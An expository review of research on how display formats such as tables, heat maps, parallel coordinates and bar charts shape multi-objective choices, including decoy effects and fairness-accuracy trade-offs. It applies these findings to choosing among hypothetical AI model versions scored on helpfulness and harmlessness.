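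The software in the experiment used an *aspiration-based* search. The user sets a target level for an objective, sees which options reach it, and then raises or lowers the levels until one option stands out. Suppose a developer first asks for at least 85% harmlessness, which removes A, and then for at least 80% helpfulness, which leaves only B. If the developer had started by asking for at least 85% helpfulness, only A would have remained. A display that draws attention to one objective first could therefore change the result, unless the user goes back and tries other levels.

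Gettinger and colleagues found that the display considerably influenced how people searched through the options, but did not appear to affect how consistent they were weeks later.

Equal consistency doesn't mean that the displays led to the same choices. Suppose 100 people use a table and 70 of them choose A, while another 100 use a heat map and 70 of them choose B. If everyone confirms their choice a month later, both groups are equally consistent, but 70% of the first group chose A, compared with at most 30% of the second. Equal consistency is, however, evidence against the idea that one display produced hasty choices that people later regretted.

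### Understanding a trade-off

Taieb-Maimon, Limonad and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluating Multivariate Visualizations as Multi-objective Decision Aids*, developed a way to test how well a display helps people understand trade-offs between objectives. They treat this understanding as "a proxy to more sensible decision making". They compared a plain table with parallel coordinates and with an adapted *self-organising map*, which uses an algorithm to place similar options near each other on a grid. They concluded that parallel coordinates worked better than the table, but did not conclude the same about the map.

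One likely reason is that parallel coordinates make conflict between two objectives visible even when there are many options. Most of the lines between two neighbouring axes cross when options that do well on one objective tend to do badly on the other, and few cross when the objectives rise and fall together. A reader of a table would have to compare many rows to notice either pattern. The self-organising map makes it easy to find options like the one a person already has in mind, but its grid has no helpfulness or harmlessness axis, so distance on it does not directly give an exchange rate between the two.

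The advantage of parallel coordinates depends on the order of the axes. With five objectives, any order puts only four of the ten pairs side by side. If a designer places cost and speed between helpfulness and harmlessness, the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness no longer appears as crossing lines. Johansson and Forsell's survey of research on parallel coordinates found 23 papers that evaluated the technique with users. Seven of those examined the layout of the axes and nine compared parallel coordinates with other techniques, so there is less evidence for any particular comparison than the total suggests.

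Shading can also make tables easier to understand. *Perceptual Commensuration in Decision Tables* (2017) reports experiments in which people used tables filled with either numbers or shades of grey. The experiments measured comprehension by whether people could identify dominance and *non-additivity*, which is when the value of a score on one attribute depends on the score on another. People did better on both tests with grey shades than with numbers. OpenSafeIntent's utility score from the first section is an example of non-additivity, because helpfulness adds nothing to the score once an answer is unsafe.

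Both tests concern reading the options correctly, but people who read them equally well can still want different balances. Shading may help people reject options like D but give them little help choosing among A, B and C. Every option in the problems Gettinger and colleagues used was on the Pareto front, so there were no dominated options for a heat map to reveal.

Which format works best also depends on what people need to learn from it. Kanjanabose (2015) compared data tables, scatterplots and parallel coordinates on accuracy and speed in four tasks. Tables were best for looking up values, while parallel coordinates were generally best for finding clusters, noticing outliers and detecting changes. This is roughly what cognitive fit theory would predict. A developer with fifty versions of a model might see from the clusters that most are either very cautious or very permissive, but would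 still have to decide which kind to release.

Researchers often test how well people read a display, even when all the options are on the Pareto front. *Visualisation with treemaps and sunbursts in many-objective optimisation* describes a small experiment with sets of 50 non-dominated options, which had 3, 9 or 10 objectives. The displays were heat maps, parallel coordinates, a scatter of points whose distances reflected dominance relations, and sunbursts, which arrange data in concentric rings. The researchers tested whether users could identify options of interest and how accurately they selected them. A selection counted as accurate if it matched the option described in the question, so every participant had the same target whatever their own priorities.

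### Speed and ease

Dimara, Bezerianos and Dragicevic (2018), in *Conceptual and Methodological Issues in Evaluating Multidimensional Visualizations for Decision Support*, compared three interactive displays for choosing holiday packages: a table, parallel coordinates and a scatterplot matrix, which is a grid with one scatterplot for each pair of attributes. Before participants chose a holiday, the researchers trained them, partly by talking them through the displays, and used simple analytic tasks to check that they could use the displays. The three displays performed about equally well on most measures. The table had a slight advantage, mainly because people decided faster with it.

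If parallel coordinates are hard to learn but good at showing trade-offs, that training should have helped people use them, yet the table still did slightly better. This result disagrees with the finding of Taieb-Maimon and colleagues, but the two studies measured different things. Taieb-Maimon and colleagues tested how well people understood trade-offs, while the table's clearest advantage in the holiday experiment was speed. A person can decide quickly with a table and still understand less about how the objectives conflict.

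*Improving Visualization Design for Effective Multi-Objective Decision Making* (Dy, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2022) compared heat maps, parallel coordinates, scatterplot matrices and radar charts. A radar chart gives each objective its own spoke and joins an option's scores into a polygon. The researchers varied the number of options and the number of objectives or attributes on which options were scored, and measured how quickly and accurately people selected the best option. People chose faster with heat maps, but no chart type had a strong advantage in accuracy.

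The two results on speed are compatible because Dy and colleagues did not include a plain table and Dimara and colleagues did not include a heat map. A heat map also keeps the rows and columns of a table, so both results could come from this layout, which lets people find an option's score on any objective without tracing one line among many or moving between panels.

Dy and colleagues also suggest that people consider only a limited number of dimensions, however many the chart shows. This limit could matter more than the chart type. Suppose a dashboard gives scores on ten objectives and a reader considers only four. The other six then don't affect the reader's choice, even if the reader would call some of them important. If harmlessness is one of the six, and the four versions otherwise differ only in helpfulness, A beats B and C. Moving harmlessness to the first column might change the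 choice far more than turning the table into a heat map. This is an inference from the limit, since Dy and colleagues compared chart types and amounts of data, not column order.

It is less certain that showing less data makes choices more accurate. According to one published summary of *Improving Visualization Design for Effective Multi-Objective Decision Making*, accuracy improved when people saw fewer options and considered fewer dimensions. According to another, the evidence on chart complexity is mixed. Removing an objective may also leave out something that somebody cares about, which such accuracy scores cannot measure.

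People's opinions of a display are a poor guide to their performance with it. In an earlier experiment on choosing portfolios, Kiesling, Gettinger and colleagues (2011) found that people who used parallel coordinates considered the method easier and the selection less effortful than people who used heat maps did. Dy and colleagues, however, found that people were faster with heat maps, though the tasks and participants were different. Gettinger and colleagues found discrepancies between people's evaluations and objective measures within a single experiment. Dimara and colleagues' results suggest that indirect measures of people's confidence in a choice may distinguish between displays better than asking them directly.

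### Whether a choice fits a person's priorities

Researchers can easily record speed and satisfaction, but they need a standard to judge whether a choice is good. Some experimenters include one option that is better than the others on every attribute and count how many people find it. This gives a clear right answer but removes the trade-off. Dimara and colleagues instead asked people how much each attribute mattered to them and checked whether their choices were consistent with their answers.

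In a simple version of such a check, a developer says that helpfulness deserves 60% of the weight and harmlessness 40%. The weighted sum from the first section then gives each version a score. The last column shows where each score falls in the range from the worst on the list to the best.

| Version | Weighted score | Rank | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 86 | 1 | 100% |
| B | 84 | 2 | 71% |
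| C | 80 | 3 | 14% |
| D | 79 | 4 | 0% |

B is one rank below A and C is one rank below B, but B's score is close to A's and C's is close to D's. Dy and colleagues used both rank-based and score-based measures of accuracy because they considered multi-objective decisions hard to evaluate objectively. Two displays could have the same result on one measure and very different results on the other. If half the users of one display chose A and half chose C, their average rank would be 2, the same as if everyone had chosen B, but their average share of the possible gain would be 57% instead of 71%.

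The check also depends on what people mean by a weight. Suppose the developer gives helpfulness a weight of 55%. With the percentages as they stand, A scores 85.5 and B 84.5, so A is the correct choice. But a common way to combine objectives with different units is to rescale each one first, so that the worst version on the list gets 0 and the best gets 1. A then scores 0.55 and B 0.575, so B is the correct choice. The two calculations lead to different correct choices for anyone who puts between 50% and 57% of the weight on helpfulness, and people who simply say how important something is may have neither calculation in mind.

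Errors of this kind make real differences between displays harder to detect. Dimara and colleagues call for more sensitive measures of decision support, so their finding that the displays were comparable is weak evidence that displays don't matter. Small samples also make differences in simple counts harder to detect. A researcher needs a little over 160 people for each display to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 45% in the share of people choosing C, at the usual 5% significance level.

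Scoring choices against people's stated priorities is especially difficult if people construct their preferences while choosing, as *Visual Analysis for Multi Attribute Choice* (Cibulski, 2024) describes. Suppose a table leads one group to think harmlessness matters most and choose B, while a scatterplot leads another to think helpfulness matters most and choose A. If the researcher asks about priorities afterwards, every choice will match them, so the two displays will get identical accuracy scores despite leading to opposite choices. Asking beforehand avoids this, but then someone who learns from the display that giving up a little helpfulness gains a lot of harmlessness, and sensibly changes their mind, counts as having made a mistake.

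Financial experiments can judge people's choices while relying less on what they say about themselves. *An Experimental Study of Financial Portfolio Selection with Visual Analytics* (Savikhin, Lam and colleagues, 2011) tested PortfolioCompare, a program for building portfolios from a set of funds and comparing their risk and return. The study measured each person's risk tolerance in a separate task. People who used the program chose portfolios closer to their own risk tolerance than the comparison group did.

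This is better evidence that a display can affect the option chosen, but the effect need not go in one direction. Suppose that without the program, half the participants take more risk than they would like and the other half take less. A program that helped both halves could leave the average risk unchanged. Likewise, if a chart of the assistant's versions moved ten developers from A to B and another ten from B to A, in line with what each wanted, the choice shares would stay the same, and a researcher who compared only those shares would miss the effect.

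*FinVis* (2009) reports that people made better portfolio decisions with an interactive financial tool than with a table of the same information. The tool helped them understand how investments were correlated and so benefit from diversification. Combining investments that don't rise and fall together can reduce risk without reducing the average return, so an investor who fails to diversify may hold a portfolio that another one dominates. Part of the improvement could therefore come from avoiding dominated options like D, which is little evidence of how people choose between options on the front.

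Neither financial experiment isolates the effect of display format. Users of PortfolioCompare and FinVis could explore portfolios and see the consequences, so they may have examined more options or done less arithmetic than people with a static display. Both versions in the FinVis experiment provided the same information, but they differed in interactivity as well as in how they displayed it.

### Benefits against side effects

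A medical treatment can prevent one harm and cause another, so medical decisions can be closer in structure to the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness than a choice of holiday is. Suppose a treatment reduces the risk of cancer from 10% to 6% and raises the risk of a stroke from 2% to 4%. If nobody gets both, the total risk of getting either falls from 12% to 10%. A patient who works this out has understood the figures, but may still refuse the treatment because a stroke seems worse to them than cancer. A graph that helped every patient add correctly might change many decisions or none, depending on how many patients had been relying on the wrong total.

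According to a press release from the University of Oklahoma, a review by the psychologists Cokely and Garcia-Retamero concluded that well-designed visual aids tend to be highly effective at improving informed decision making across diverse groups of people. The review covered 36 publications from 1995 to 2016, mostly about health, with 27,885 participants from 60 countries. An informed decision is one that a person makes with a good understanding of the facts, and two equally informed patients can choose opposite treatments. The conclusion is therefore compatible with visual aids having a large effect on choices or almost none.

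The assistant's two failure rates can't be added directly like the risks in the treatment example, because they come from different sets of requests, whereas both medical risks apply to the same patients. A graph that encouraged people to add the failure rates would make A and B look tied at 30, although B fails almost twice as often as A if 1% of requests are harmful.

### From holidays and portfolios to AI systems

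The results about reading a display should carry over best to AI trade-offs, because they depend least on the subject. A table of refusal rates is as easy to search as a table of hotel prices, and lines for fifty AI models tangle just as lines for fifty holidays do. Dy and colleagues found that people who often used charts performed better, so engineers who look at evaluation plots every day may read them more accurately than the participants in these experiments.

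Seeing dominance could help less in practice, because software can remove dominated versions before anyone sees the list. A developer would then not need a heat map to reject D. But the software would rely on measured scores, which can change with the judge that grades the answers. If D's true refusal rate were 91% rather than 85%, D would no longer be dominated. A developer may therefore want to see D, with an indication of how uncertain its scores are.

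Results about how satisfied and how fast people are when choosing among many options are more relevant to some AI decisions than to others. Gettinger and colleagues studied long lists of good options, like those facing a developer with dozens of trained versions of a model, each scored on many tests. A company choosing between three products on two objectives has six numbers to read. These are easy to find in any of the formats, so a format's effect on search matters less, and its effect on how good each score seems may matter more.

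Findings on whether a display moves people along the Pareto front are the hardest to apply to AI systems. Someone choosing a holiday knows roughly what a cheaper hotel is worth to them, but few buyers of AI systems know what another 5 points of refusals are worth. The evaluability hypothesis predicts that the comparisons a display encourages will influence these buyers more, so an experiment with holidays could underestimate the effect for AI systems. However, a company can spend weeks on the decision and involve several people, which could correct a first impression that a participant in a short experiment would act on.

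The standard for a good investment choice also transfers poorly to AI development. An investor bears both the risk and the return, so it is reasonable to judge the choice by the investor's own attitude to risk. An AI developer chooses a balance for users who want helpful answers and for other people whom a harmful answer might hurt. A display could help the developer choose exactly according to their own priorities and still lead to a balance that most of those people would reject.

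Experiments on consumer choices show that the display format can change which option people choose when one of the options is inferior. In *Impacts of Visualizations on Decoy Effects* (Jeong, Oh and colleagues, 2021), two kinds of bar chart reduced the effect that an inferior option normally has on the choice between the others.

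## How an added inferior option changes the choice

Adding an inferior option can make people more likely to choose one of the others. Psychologists call this the *attraction effect*, or decoy effect. In a well-known example that Jeong and colleagues describe, 32 of 100 people chose a $125 print-and-web subscription to The Economist over a cheaper subscription. When the list also offered print alone for the same $125, 84 of 100 chose print and web.

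### A fifth version of the assistant

Suppose a developer is choosing between A and B, and then adds version E.

| Version | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 80% |
| B | 80% | 90% |
| E | 88% | 78% |

A dominates E because it scores two points higher on both objectives. B does not dominate E, because E is more helpful than B. Researchers call E the *decoy*, A the *target* and B the *competitor*.

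E's weighted sum is two points below A's at every weight, and adding E gives people who preferred B to A no reason to switch. If people judge each version separately by a fixed weight, adding E cannot increase A's choice share. This principle is called *regularity*, and people's choices violate it if A's share rises from 50% to 57% when E is added.

One explanation for this effect is that A and B are hard to choose between, and A being better than E on both objectives gives people an easy reason to choose it. Another is that the decoy changes how much each objective seems to matter. With only A and B on the list, harmlessness ranges from 80% to 90%. Adding E extends the range down to 78%, so the 10-point gap between A and B covers only 83% of it. Someone who judged differences on each objective relative to its range would then prefer A whenever the weight on the other objective was above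 about 0.45, instead of 0.5. A third explanation is that people pay most attention to comparisons between similar options. A is better than E, the option most like it, on both objectives, but better than B on only one.

All these explanations require people to notice that A is better than E. A display that makes this obvious could therefore help people reject E and also push more of them towards A.

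### Decoys on scatterplots

Dimara, Bezerianos and Dragicevic (2017) tested this with 305 people recruited online in *The Attraction Effect in Information Visualization*. Participants chose between two gyms, one cleaner and the other with more varied machines. Some saw only these two, while others also saw a decoy slightly worse than one of them. Half the groups saw the options in a table and half in a scatterplot, with about 50 people in each group.

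With the table, a decoy for the gym with more variety raised that gym's share by 20 percentage points, but a decoy for the cleaner gym lowered that gym's share by 6. With the scatterplot, the decoy for the gym with more variety raised its share by 3 points, and the decoy for the cleaner gym raised its share by 18. For each format, the sum of the two changes is the difference between a gym's share with a decoy for it and its share with a decoy for its rival. This difference was about 14 points with the table and 21 with the scatterplot.

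This is good evidence that the effect can occur with a scatterplot, but not that scatterplots strengthen it. The groups were small, and the researchers dropped a planned comparison of the effects because it required equal group sizes.

Their second experiment used scatterplots with many more options. Seventy-three people chose among lottery tickets that differed in prize and chance of winning, and received a small bonus if their tickets won. Each plot had two tickets that no other ticket dominated, such as an 83% chance of $12 and a 50% chance of $20. Between 10 and 20 decoys clustered near one of them, and a few other dominated tickets were scattered elsewhere. Participants saw each pair twice, with the cluster near a different ticket each time.

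The average swing was 15 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 10 to 22. In 69% of the paired choices, people picked the same ticket both times. They followed the decoys in 23% and went against them in 8%. But Dimara and colleagues excluded the 27% of recruits who always chose the ticket with the better chance of winning. Their swing was zero by definition, and including them would have reduced the average to about 10 points.

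Another, simpler explanation for part of this result is that a cluster of dots attracts the eye, so people may overlook a competing option that stands alone. An earlier test with real datasets was inconclusive, so the researchers suggest that the effect may be small outside specially designed examples.

### Reducing the effect

Dimara, Bailly and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating the Attraction Effect with Visualizations*, used the same lottery task to test two remedies. For the first, they outlined the tickets on the Pareto front in orange and told participants that these were the best options. Among 207 people, the swing was 11 points without the outline and 5 with it. The confidence interval for the difference ran from −1 to 12 points, so the outline may have had no effect.

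The other remedy made people delete every ticket they didn't want until one remained. Among 203 people, the swing was 8 points for those who clicked on their choice and 1.3 points for those who deleted the rest. The interval for this difference runs from 2 to 11 points.

The reason deletion worked is less clear. The researchers expected people to clear away the decoys and then compare the two good tickets. But in 65% of trials, participants deleted the target or the competitor while at least one decoy was still on the screen. Deleting tickets also took about 14 minutes, compared with 6.5 for clicking, so people may have thought for longer. Deletion changes the task as well as the display, so its effect can't be attributed to the display alone.

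### Do bar charts protect people?

In an experiment that kept the task the same, Jeong and colleagues found that bar charts reduce the effect. About 468 people chose magazine subscriptions, video streaming plans, coffee gift cards and phone plans. Each person saw one of five formats, either with or without a decoy. The *one-sided* bar chart drew both attributes in the same direction, and the *two-sided* one drew them in opposite directions from a central line. The figures below, calculated from the reported choice shares, show how often people picked the target, excluding those who picked the decoy.

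| Format | Without decoy | With decoy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 54.7% | 75.8% | 21 |
| Scatterplot | 48.4% | 60.5% | 12 |
| Parallel coordinates | 49.5% | 60.4% | 11 |
| One-sided bars | 55.7% | 64.9% | 9 |
| Two-sided bars | 57.7% | 62.0% | 4 |

The researchers base their conclusion on the change being statistically significant for the first three formats but not for the bar charts. But the change was almost the same for the one-sided bar chart as for parallel coordinates, though only the latter was significant. The contrast between the table and the two-sided bars is more convincing, although the researchers report no direct test of it.

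The researchers' explanation is that many participants were working out a price per cup or per issue, which bars made easier. That advantage may not carry over to choices between AI models, because dividing helpfulness by harmlessness doesn't give a useful number.

People also made the clear mistake of choosing the decoy more often with the scatterplot (14.6% of choices) than with the table (10.5%) or parallel coordinates (4%). In the gym experiment, only one person chose a decoy, but that experiment had excluded people who failed a test of reading scatterplots.

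### Option by option or objective by objective

A designer can also group the same numbers by objective, as in the first arrangement below, or by option, as in the second.

```
helpfulness     E 88    A 90    B 80
harmlessness    E 78    A 80    B 90

E   helpfulness 88    harmlessness 78
A   helpfulness 90    harmlessness 80
B   helpfulness 80    harmlessness 90
```

In the first arrangement, readers can easily compare 88 with 90 and 78 with 80, and see that A scores higher than E on both objectives. The second encourages them to form an overall impression of each version. If they weigh the objectives equally, that impression is 83 for E and 85 for both A and B, so E looks slightly worse than both, and dominating E gives A no advantage over B. The effect could reverse if E's resemblance to A makes A look worse.

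Andrea Cataldo and Andrew Cohen reported results in 2019 that fitted this account. The attraction effect appeared when they grouped the bars in a chart by attribute and disappeared when they grouped them by option. A reanalysis of their later data found a weak reversal with one set of charts grouped by option, where the decoy made the target less popular.

*A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect* (Hasan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger experiment that did not confirm the difference. The researchers had their design reviewed and accepted before they collected data. Of the 2,293 people they recruited, 1,996 saw choices with a decoy. Each person made 12 choices among goods such as laptops, apartments and paper towels, half presented with numbers and half with bar charts. The researchers varied the layout between people and the order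 of the options from one choice to the next.

Excluding choices of the decoy, people picked the target 60.2% of the time when the layout was organized by option and 60.3% when it was organized by attribute. Without an attraction effect, the figure would be 50%, because each good was the target equally often. A 60% share corresponds to a swing of about 20 points, similar to the one in the gym experiment.

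Hasan and colleagues suggest that the experiments may disagree because they differ in length. People who make a long series of choices may develop effort-saving shortcuts, which could depend more on which comparisons the layout makes easy. If so, the shorter experiment is a better guide to how someone makes a one-time choice of AI model. Layout may still matter in particular arrangements. When bar charts showed the options in the order decoy, target, competitor, the target's share was 66.6% with an attribute-by-attribute layout and 59.9% with an option-by-option layout.

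The order of the options had a clearer effect. Across both layouts, the target's share was 66.1% when the decoy came first and the target second, but 56.1% when the target came first, the competitor second and the decoy last. This is probably because people compare neighbouring options more often.

### Is the effect limited to numbers?

Some researchers doubt that the attraction effect matters outside simple numerical tables. In 2014, Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin reported that it did not appear when people chose between pictures of fruit, with a mouldy apple or a bruised orange as the decoy. In a gambling task, the decoy nearly doubled the target's share when the chances of winning were shown as numbers, but the effect disappeared when they were shown as pie charts. Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn also failed to find the effect with images and verbal descriptions, and a later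 study found no effect when people chose films by title.

Defenders of the effect questioned whether these were fair tests. People cannot be influenced by dominance they don't notice, and strong existing tastes leave little room for a decoy to matter. Someone who dislikes oranges will choose the apple whatever is next to it. Dimara and colleagues add that the pie charts showed only the chance of winning, and that the prize was still a printed number. Other researchers have found the effect without numbers, for example when people judged which rectangle was largest.

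The registered report supports part of each position, because bar charts weakened the effect without removing it. The target's share was 62.3% with numbers and 58.2% with bar charts, swings of about 25 and 16 points. In an exploratory analysis, this difference appeared only for the goods taken from an earlier experiment, not for the laptops, apartments and cars the researchers had added. Numerical displays don't always produce the effect. In a 2023 study of choices between tasks that varied in difficulty and length, Yanjun Liu and Jennifer Trueblood found a weak reversal with numerical displays.

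An AI dashboard shows explicit scores, so the experiments with charts resemble it more closely than those with fruit or films. If buyers instead try the assistants themselves or choose from a list of model names, the failures with pictures and titles are more relevant.

### Menus that include older AI models

None of these experiments used AI models, so applying their results to a menu of assistants is an inference. If a menu lists an older model (E), its successor (A) and another company's model (B) in that order with their scores, A should gain some support from buyers who would otherwise be undecided between A and B. That order produced the strongest effect in the registered report. Moving E to the end should reduce A's advantage without hiding any information.

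The decoy effect may be smaller for AI trade-offs than the overall results suggest, because helpfulness and harmlessness are both percentages. The laptops, apartments and cars in Hasan and colleagues' study also had two attributes on similar scales, and the target's share for these goods was about 58%. One explanation is that similar scales encourage people to compare an option's two scores with each other, so they pay less attention to how the target compares with the decoy.

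An older model is a decoy only if it has no other advantage. If E is cheaper than A, or already works with a company's software, A doesn't dominate it and some buyers have a good reason to choose it. Automatically hiding models that seem dominated could therefore remove one that some buyers would want, because the menu's designer may not know everything a buyer cares about. Dimara and colleagues suggest making such tools optional.

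Removing only some of the dominated versions could make a menu less balanced. In the full list of five, D is a decoy for B and E is a decoy for A. Jeong and colleagues describe an online study in which people chose between fictional fighters. Giving the competing fighter its own decoy reduced the effect of the first decoy. Removing D but keeping E could therefore help A more than keeping both, while C has no decoy in either case.

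A buyer who is influenced by E is not necessarily making a mistake. E and A together show that the company has improved its model on both objectives, so the buyer might have reason to expect further improvements. The lottery tickets gave no comparable information, and of the 65 people who answered questions about the clusters, only 4 said they had thought of an explanation for them while choosing.

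## Experiments on fairness against performance in AI models

Researchers testing displays of AI models have mostly studied the trade-off between a model's performance and how evenly it treats groups such as men and women. The most direct experiments count how often people choose each model when they see the same results as text or as bar charts, and their findings conflict.

### How much accuracy people will give up for fairness

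A bank can try to be fair by keeping gender and race out of its lending algorithm. The algorithm may still wrongly reject more women than men, because income and other inputs differ between the groups. Adjusting it to even out the mistakes usually makes it less accurate overall.

Mourali, Novakowski and colleagues (2025), in *Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States*, asked 1,975 American adults to choose between a more accurate algorithm and a more equal one. The sample roughly matched the population in age, gender and ethnicity. Each person read short descriptions and tables about lending, insurance and healthcare, and made 12 choices. Overall, people picked the more equal algorithm 53.5% of the time.

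| What varied | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost by choosing the more equal algorithm | 65% chose it | 56% | 39% |
| Extra mistakes about the disadvantaged group under the more accurate algorithm | 47% | 53% | 61% |

Raising the accuracy loss from 5 to 20 points cut support for the more equal algorithm by about 25 points, while raising the gap in mistakes by the same amount increased support by 14 points. If people read both figures as percentage points, they were willing to give up a little over half a point of accuracy to close the gap by one point. But the table used wording such as women being "20% more likely to be misclassified", which could also mean a relative increase of a fifth.

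Choices differed widely between groups, which the averages don't show. Democrats chose the more equal algorithm about 66% of the time and Republicans about 33%. Women chose it 62% of the time and men 49%.

Mourali and colleagues worried that percentages had made the consequences hard to grasp, so they ran a second experiment with counts. They told 594 people how many out of every 100 qualified men and women each algorithm would wrongly refuse a loan, and how mistakes would affect the bank and applicants. Support for the more equal algorithm was 83% when it was 2 points less accurate, 68% at 5 points, 38% at 10 and 15% at 15. The researchers dropped a 20-point condition because a typing error had given one algorithm a 917% rate of wrong refusals.

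At a 10-point loss, support was 38% with counts and 56% with percentages. The format may explain this difference, but so may the explanation, the topics and the sample, which the researchers also changed. In addition, everyone in the second experiment compared the same accurate algorithm with several equal ones that differed in accuracy. Seeing accuracy change from one choice to the next may have drawn more attention to it.

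The wording also affected who seemed to be harmed by the lower accuracy. In one condition, the accurate algorithm wrongly refused 5 of every 100 qualified men and 25 of every 100 qualified women, while the equal one wrongly refused 15 of every 100 in both groups. If there are as many qualified men as women, the total number of wrong refusals is the same, so the equal algorithm's extra mistakes must be loans to people who don't repay, which lose the bank money. People might give up less accuracy if they thought this would harm applicants rather than the bank.

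People's choices also depend on what the decision is about. In *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (2026), participants who had to choose between fairness and accuracy favoured the most accurate option except in a scenario about jobs. The public has no single preferred trade-off between the two that could be used to judge whether a display has misled people.

### Text against bar charts

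*My Model is Unfair, Do People Even Care?* (Gaba, Kaufman and colleagues, 2023) tested how the display of a trade-off affects people's choices. The study adapted the *trust game*, in which economists measure trust by how much money one player hands to another without a guarantee of getting any back. Participants chose which of two AI models to invest with. One model had paid men and women the same return in the past, and the other had paid one gender more but had a higher average return.

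| Model | Return for men | Return for women | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| Biased | 40% | 80% | 60% | 40 points |

Participants saw only the returns for men and women. They had to average the two numbers to compare performance and subtract one from the other to compare fairness.

The researchers ran three experiments.

| Experiment | People analysed | Display | Chose the fair model |
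|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,326 | Text | 49.8% |
| 1 | | Bar chart | 34.8% |
| 2 | 410 | Text, in eight wordings | 40.95% |
| 2 | | Bar chart, in four styles | 42.71% |
| 3 | 209 | Bar chart without a warning | 38.0% |
| 3 | | Bar chart with a warning on the biased model | 54.2% |
| 3 | | Bar chart with a warning on the fair model | 25.4% |

In Experiment 1, each person saw either text or bar charts and made 48 choices. Half invested for themselves and half for a client whose gender they didn't know. The fair model's return was 50% for some people and 10% for others. The biased model's average return was 10 or 20 points higher than the fair model's, and the gap between its returns for men and women varied widely.

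Participants chose the fair model 15 percentage points more often when the trade-off was shown as text than when it was shown as bar charts. This difference was about as large as the one between women, who chose the fair model 48.7% of the time, and men, who chose it 35.9% of the time.

Gaba and colleagues attribute the result to the comparisons that each format makes easy. Readers can easily subtract numbers in a sentence, so they notice the gap between men and women. On a bar chart, the tallest bar stands out (visual salience), and in most pairs it belongs to the biased model. Participants' written reasons fit this account. Those who compared the gaps usually chose the fair model, while people who saw bar charts more often said they had chosen the higher return for their own gender.

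Some participants could choose the fair model out of self-interest. A man investing for himself with the pair above, for example, would expect 50% from the fair model and 40% from the biased one. People investing for themselves chose the fair model 59.0% of the time when the bias was against their own gender and 21.7% when it was in their favour. For a client of unknown gender, the figures were closer, at 50.1% and 38.3%. But text also raised the fair model's share when the bias favoured the participant's own gender, so self-interest cannot explain the whole effect of format.

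The explanation also limits how far the result applies to choosing between assistants. In the investment game, people had to work out both objectives from other numbers, and text seems to have made one calculation easier. A dashboard for versions A to D would show helpfulness and harmlessness directly. The difference between A's 90% and 80% does not measure anything a developer wants, so making the subtraction easier would not favour either objective. The investment game is more like a dashboard that lists refusal rates for several groups of users, where readers have to notice for themselves that one group is refused more often.

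Participants also received the same pay whatever they chose, and no investment took place. Picking the fair model cost them nothing, so more of them probably chose it than would have with their own savings at stake. It is harder to say whether real money would widen or narrow the difference between text and bar charts.

### Counting resamples as people

Experiment 2 tested whether the result held for other wordings and chart styles. Half the participants read text and half saw bar charts. The fair model always returned 50%. The biased model returned either 55% to one gender and 65% to the other, or 35% and 85%. Changing the wording, making the bars horizontal, or coloring them pink and blue made little difference. But this time the fair model did slightly better with bar charts than with text.

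Gaba and colleagues report that this difference of 1.76 points is highly significant (F = 451, p < 0.001). Their test overstates how certain the result is. This objection is inferred from the degrees of freedom they report, and they do not raise it.

The researchers used the *bootstrap*: they drew a random sample from their participants, putting each person back after drawing them, until the sample was as large as the original group. Some people appeared several times and others not at all. They calculated the share who chose the fair model, and repeated this 100 times. The variation among those 100 shares is a good estimate of how much the result might have differed with other participants.

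However, they put the 100 shares into a significance test as if each were a separate observation. Experiment 2 had 12 displays, 4 pairs of returns and 2 genders, which makes 96 combinations. Resampling each 100 times gives 9,600 values, and subtracting one for each of the 96 averages leaves the 9,504 degrees of freedom that the researchers report. This figure depends on the number of resamples, and would be the same if 40 people had taken part.

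If each of the roughly 205 people per format had made one choice, the *standard error* of the difference between formats (how far it would typically vary by chance) would be about 4.9 points. The observed difference of 1.76 points is about a third of that. Averaging 100 resamples as if they were new data divides the standard error by 10, so the same difference seems to be 3.6 standard errors. With 10,000 resamples, it would seem to be 36. The reported F of 451 corresponds to about 21 standard errors.

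Each person made several choices, which gives more information than one. But even if that halved the standard error to about 2.5 points, the difference would still be smaller than one standard error. Experiment 2 therefore gives no good evidence that bar charts make people more likely to choose the fair model. It found almost no format effect, though the results are uncertain enough that there could be a modest one in either direction.

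Experiment 1's main result holds up under the same check. Its significance was tested with a regression on individual choices that, as Gaba and colleagues describe it, did not allow for each person's 48 choices being related. But with about 600 men and women per format, the standard error would be less than 3 points even if each person had made the same choice 48 times, and the difference was 15 points.

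### Why Experiments 1 and 2 disagree

Chance is also unlikely to explain why the experiments disagree. One found a 15-point advantage for text and the other a 2-point disadvantage. On the same cautious assumption of one choice per person, this 17-point difference is nearly three standard errors.

Gaba and colleagues reply that the two experiments cannot validly be compared, because Experiment 1 covered many levels of bias and Experiment 2 only two. They are right that the overall shares are not comparable. In Experiment 2, only 25.70% chose the fair model when the alternative was mildly biased, compared with 57.95% when it was severely biased. Support for the fair model would therefore be higher in an experiment with more severely biased alternatives, regardless of the display.

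But each experiment showed text readers and chart readers the same pairs of models. A different mixture of pairs would raise or lower both groups' results, but would not by itself remove the difference between them. The reply holds only if the size of the format effect depends on the pair.

That is possible. Experiment 1 included models with much lower returns, and some in which one gender lost money. A display can also have little effect when nearly everyone already agrees, and some groups in Experiment 2 may have been close to unanimous, since people strongly favoured whichever model suited their own gender. But the effect on the other pairs would have to be large. If the pairs in Experiment 2 had made up a quarter of the choices in Experiment 1, text would need an advantage of about 21 points on the other pairs to produce the overall advantage of 15 points.

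The researchers could check this with data they already have, because the pairs in Experiment 2 came from the range in Experiment 1. If text and bar charts produced similar choices for those pairs in Experiment 1, the reply is right. If text already did much better, something else must have changed. Perhaps seeing the same pairs in several wordings or styles made people in Experiment 2 examine the numbers more carefully.

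Gaba and colleagues also break their own rule. They introduce Experiment 2 as a fairer comparison between text and charts, and reject the comparison only after seeing its result. Later, they compare Experiment 3, which used the same pairs as Experiment 2, with the text condition from Experiment 1.

Text probably led people to choose the fairer model more often for some range of returns, but the range is unclear. Designers therefore cannot rely on replacing a chart with a paragraph to make users care more about fairness.

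### Warning labels

In Experiment 3, everyone saw bar charts. Some charts had the label "This robot is unfair to a specific gender" above the biased model, some had it above the fair model, and some had no label. Each person saw all three kinds in random order.

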